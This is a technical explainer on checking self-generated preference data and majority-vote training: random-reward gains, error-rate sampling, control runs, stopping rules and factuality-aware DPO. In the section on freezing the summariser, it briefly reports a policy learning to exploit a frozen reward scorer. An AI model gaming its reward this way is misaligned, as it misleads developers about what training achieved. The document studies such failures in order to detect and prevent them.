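Random errors barely changed the direction, but errors with a common pattern eventually reversed it. This is a serious concern for summary targets because a summariser's tendencies affect all the chosen responses in a similar way, so adding prompts would not cancel them out.

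Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with votes and with known answers. Among the difficult test problems, 66 started with a wrong majority answer. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of them had a correct majority answer, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. These problems were not in the training data, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

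Training on known answers still gave better results than training on votes. The accuracy of single responses rose by similar amounts, 26 percentage points with known answers and 24 with votes. But the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with known answers, and to only 77.2% with votes. Training on votes mostly brought single responses closer to the accuracy the model could already achieve by voting.

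The result covers short runs of reinforcement learning on maths. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to work less well where the same misconception affects many questions. For example, a policy that tends to assign all of a scientist's prizes to their best-known field would make the same kind of mistake about Curie and many other people, and the wrong pairs would reinforce one another.

### Gains from uninformative rewards

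Better test scores don't prove that the votes or judgements contained useful information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it trained on correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or became worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on a more recent contest, AIME 2025.

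One explanation for gains from uninformative rewards is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could supply the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation by training the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable and at most marginal gains, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

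Another explanation is that clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities, may strengthen responses the model already favours, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts more emphasis on the model's existing abilities, arguing that random training can make a useful skill easier to bring out if the model can already use it in response to the prompt. These explanations may all be partly right, since the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

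Plain DPO should be less prone to this effect, because the first updates from randomly labelled pairs cancel on average. The swapped-pair test by Jiang and colleagues also suggests that the order of their pairs carried information. Adding an imitation term weakens this protection, because the term raises the probability of whichever text the rule selects.

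## Checking the data and the trained model

Better test scores alone can mislead, so a developer deciding whether to use a dataset of summary targets needs other evidence, which four checks can provide. The first two come before training, when stopping wastes the least work.

| Check | What it measures | Cost | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 200 random pairs | The share of pairs in the wrong order | Half an hour to 23 hours of judging | The true share could exceed a limit fixed in advance |
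| Compare summaries with their samples and with the facts | Whether errors come from the summariser or an earlier step | Reading the samples and looking up each claim | Rejected summaries are often correct, or chosen ones often false |
| Train control models | What the summaries and their order each contribute | At least two more training runs | Random order works just as well |
| Test after every round | Whether accuracy still rises with agreement | A few hundred questions with reliable answers | Agreement rises and accuracy doesn't |

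### Choosing the outside standard

The developer first has to decide what makes one response better than another. General human preference is the usual standard, but it can miss what matters most for a particular use. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested this with more than 736 clinicians, who made 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, with negative scores for clinically meaningful failures.

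In 5,168 of the comparisons, the same clinician had scored both answers. The preferred answer scored lower than the other for harmlessness in only 4.0% of these, but it did not score higher in 46.0%. For accuracy, the figures were 2.1% and 39.0%. Many of these cases may be ties between two safe answers rather than mistakes, but a preference pair built from a tie teaches the policy nothing about safety. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did.

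The most preferred model failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred. The models did not all answer the same cases, so the difference doesn't prove that the first is more dangerous. Failure rates also varied by subject. Accuracy scores were negative for 86.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and 2.9% of answers about reproductive health.

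For medical data, judges should therefore score each response for safety before saying which they prefer, and the developer should report the results by subject. For the Curie question, a reliable reference entry is enough.

### Judging a random set of pairs

The developer draws 200 pairs at random from the filtered dataset, hides the labels and shuffles the order of the two responses. Judges then say which response is better, or that neither is. Suppose they find 30 pairs in the wrong order. The error rate is 15%, and the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

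$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.15$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, this gives an interval of about 11% to 21%. A developer who will accept at most 20% should stop, because the true error rate could be above that limit. The sample would pass with at most 28 wrong pairs. Judging 800 pairs with the same error rate would narrow the interval to about 13% to 18%.

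No published experiment gives a limit for this method, but some have measured the effect of deliberately flipping labels. *CompassDPO* (2026) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on safety pairs with plain DPO. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts that drew an unsafe response according to one of two automatic judges.

| Pairs flipped at random | Win rate | Attack success rate |
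|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.2% | 73.3% |
| None | 44.2% | 57.1% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 43.2% | 66.3% |
| 30% | 41.8% | 69.1% |

Flipping 20% of the pairs barely changed the win rate but removed more than half of the safety gain. An error rate of 15% might therefore be acceptable for style but too high for safety. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that DPO's win rate on a planning task fell only from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports much steeper losses when more than 40% of labels are flipped, and finds that fully random labels are harmful.

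Reinforcement learning may tolerate fewer errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports an experiment in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A dataset with 85% of its pairs in the right order falls between those two levels.

The developer should also check what the wrong pairs have in common. Suppose 20 of the 30 wrong pairs come from 40 medical prompts and the other 10 from 160 prompts on other subjects. Half of the medical pairs are then wrong, so as a group they carry no information about the right order. Only about 6% of the other pairs are wrong, so dropping the medical prompts would be better than discarding the whole dataset. Comparing response lengths in the same way would show whether the ordering rule's errors tend to favour longer responses.

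A language model can judge more pairs for less money, but its count of wrong pairs may be misleading. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With the same error rates on these 200 pairs, it would flag about 20 of the 30 wrong pairs and 28 of the 170 right ones, giving an apparent error rate of 24% when the actual rate is 15%. Adding more model judges helps less than their number suggests, since nine leading models gave only about as much information as two independent judges. People should therefore recheck some of the pairs the model passes and some it flags.

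### Faithful summaries and correct summaries

A summary is faithful if it accurately represents its samples and correct if its claims are true, so it can be either one without the other.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, from the six correct answers | Physics both times, from the three false answers |
| Unfaithful | Born in Warsaw, when every sample says Paris | Chemistry in 1921, when every sample says 1911 |

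Testing faithfulness and correctness separately shows which step to repair. If a chosen summary is faithful to the samples but wrong, the problem is in the samples or the ordering rule, and a better summariser won't help. If a summary is unfaithful, the summarising step needs work, even if the summary is correct. A rejected summary meant to show a factual error should be faithful and wrong.

To test faithfulness, a judge needs only the summary and its samples. The judge splits the summary into claims and counts how many samples contain each one. To test correctness, a second judge checks the summary against a reference source without seeing the samples, because six answers that agree could make a false claim look more plausible. If each summary contains five claims, the 200 pairs contain 2,000 claims to look up, so a developer might check only 50 pairs for correctness.

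If a check of 100 rejected summaries finds none that are correct, about 3% of all the rejected summaries could still be correct. If it finds several, the developer should use raw samples as the rejected responses instead.

### Training the control models

If the dataset passes, the developer trains the policy on it, along with two controls that use the same settings. The first control replaces each summary with a raw sample from the same category, which measures what summarising adds. The second keeps the summaries but assigns the chosen and rejected labels at random, which measures what the preference order adds.

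All the models need the same prompts and the same starting weights. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the prompts the same by computing semantic entropy once, with an untrained reference model, and training every method on the resulting subset. *Probe with Participation Trophies* shows why the starting weights matter. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards and got different results, although the later checkpoint had already been trained on only 5 billion more tokens. A random-reward result published for another model therefore can't replace a control.

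A single random order may also be unusually good or bad. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reassigned its preference weights at random ten times in each of four settings, and the real weights improved the preference margin more than any of the forty random versions. If the real order carried no information, it would still beat all ten random orders about one time in eleven, and all three random orders one time in four if only three were used.

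The random-order control needs to change when every chosen response is a summary and every rejected one is a raw sample. Shuffling the labels would then remove the difference in form as well as the information about quality. The control should instead pick the two categories at random and keep the summary as the chosen response.

The comparison should use the outside test, because *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a model can have a lower DPO loss than another but also a lower win rate. On 1,000 questions, two models that are each right about 60% of the time can differ by four percentage points by chance. The questions should be new to the policy, like the program-generated arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

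If random order does as well as the real order, the developer should stop, because the ordering rule has added nothing measurable. If raw samples do as well as summaries, the pairs may still be useful, but the summarising step isn't worth doing.

### Agreement and accuracy over several rounds

When training runs in rounds, the developer should plot agreement among the samples alongside accuracy on the outside test. Suppose a test of 500 questions gives these results.

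| Round | Chance that two samples agree | Accuracy on the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 58% |
| 1 | 63% | 64% |
| 2 | 78% | 65% |
| 3 | 91% | 62% |

The first round improves both agreement and accuracy. In the second, agreement rises by 15 points, but accuracy rises by only 1 point, which is within the margin of error. It is best to stop then and keep the model from round 1, rather than wait for accuracy to visibly fall.

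*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* shows that the failure can be sudden. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own majority votes on 17,398 maths problems, its accuracy on other tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, then fell as agreement among its sampled answers jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Known answers for 1% of the problems (about 174) were enough to choose a stopping point near the peak in accuracy on the other tests.

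Average accuracy can hide losses on particular questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, pooled over three models, training lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, while the average accuracy of single responses stayed flat or rose. The developer should therefore also list the questions that go from right to wrong in each round. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) argues that majority-vote training settles on one of the leading answers early, which is a reason to begin testing in the first round. A separate set of questions should be kept for the final evaluation, because using test questions to choose when to stop training inflates the scores on them.

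### Skipping uncertain prompts

One remedy is to leave out prompts with high semantic entropy. In *RESTRAIN* (2025), the chance that the majority answer was correct fell almost linearly as it received fewer votes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested this remedy by training only on the one-third of problems with the largest majorities. This delayed the collapse and let the model improve over three passes through the data. It became about as accurate as a model trained with known answers to all the problems.

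*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) also skips prompts with very low entropy, which suits preference data because each pair needs answers from two categories. *SEED-GRPO* (2025) keeps every prompt and adjusts the size of each update according to the entropy. Neither approach removes a false answer when a solid majority of the samples give it and some disagree.

### Freezing the summariser

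No published experiment appears to compare a frozen summariser with one that keeps training. The closest evidence is from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, which froze the labels by using the original model's majority answers throughout training. This made training much more stable, with similar accuracy.

Freezing doesn't always help. In an experiment in *Checking the Checkers* that rewarded self-certainty, the policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted for 150 steps. A frozen summariser would also keep summarising false samples faithfully.

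### Adding outside labels

There is stronger evidence for using a small share of outside labels. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. For 10,000 prompts, that would mean 2,000 labels, or $200 to $1,400 at the prices per pair in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Sensible targets would be prompts where the vote and the model's own judgement disagree, and subjects that did badly in the first check.

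Automatic verification can also provide the labels. Checking the majority answer with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, gave almost the same average score as training on known answers (35.40 compared with 35.56 for one of three models). Another tool was right only 25% to 39% of the time when it approved an answer. Using it to adjust the weight of each vote still improved on plain voting, but using it to discard answers made results worse.

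The first check also gives an error rate that the loss itself can allow for. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the loss of each pair, $\ell(y_w, y_l)$, with

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\ell(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of flipped pairs. At 15%, this is 1.21 times the ordinary loss minus 0.21 times the loss with the labels swapped. In *CompassDPO*, with 20% of pairs flipped, this version had an attack success rate of 60.9%, compared with 66.3% for plain DPO. But the formula assumes random errors. A related correction in reinforcement learning failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, as they would here.

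### Correcting pairs with factuality labels

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) correct the pairs themselves in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. Their method, F-DPO, labels each response as factual or false and swaps the two responses in a pair when the chosen one is false and the rejected one is factual. In the reversed Curie example, this would make the correct minority answer the chosen response.

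F-DPO then gives more weight to pairs that contrast a factual response with a false one. Their loss is $-\log \sigma(m - \beta\lambda)$, where $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $\lambda$ controls how much larger that margin must be. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the $\lambda$ of 100 that Chaduvula and colleagues used, each pair's weight in the gradient starts near 1 instead of 0.5 and stays high for much longer.

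The method was tested on 45,000 pairs, some of which included deliberately false responses written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers out of 10, and answers that scored below 5 counted as hallucinations.

| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | DPO with swapping | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
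| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

Swapping alone always improved on plain DPO, though for two of the models it did little more than undo the damage plain DPO had done. The extra weight brought most of the further gain. F-DPO doesn't always help, since Gemma-2-2B, which isn't in the table, hallucinated more after it (11.6%) than before training (9.8%).

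GPT-4o-mini also supplied the factuality labels, so the models may partly have learned what that judge accepts. TruthfulQA is a more convincing test because it has its own reference answers. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with one correct option rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with plain DPO.

Some pairs contain two false responses, and swapping can't fix them. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend keeping these pairs, but their results are mixed. Removing them raised the average factuality score in four of five models but lowered the hallucination rate in only two. For a dataset of facts, dropping these pairs seems safer because it avoids training the policy to prefer one false answer to another.
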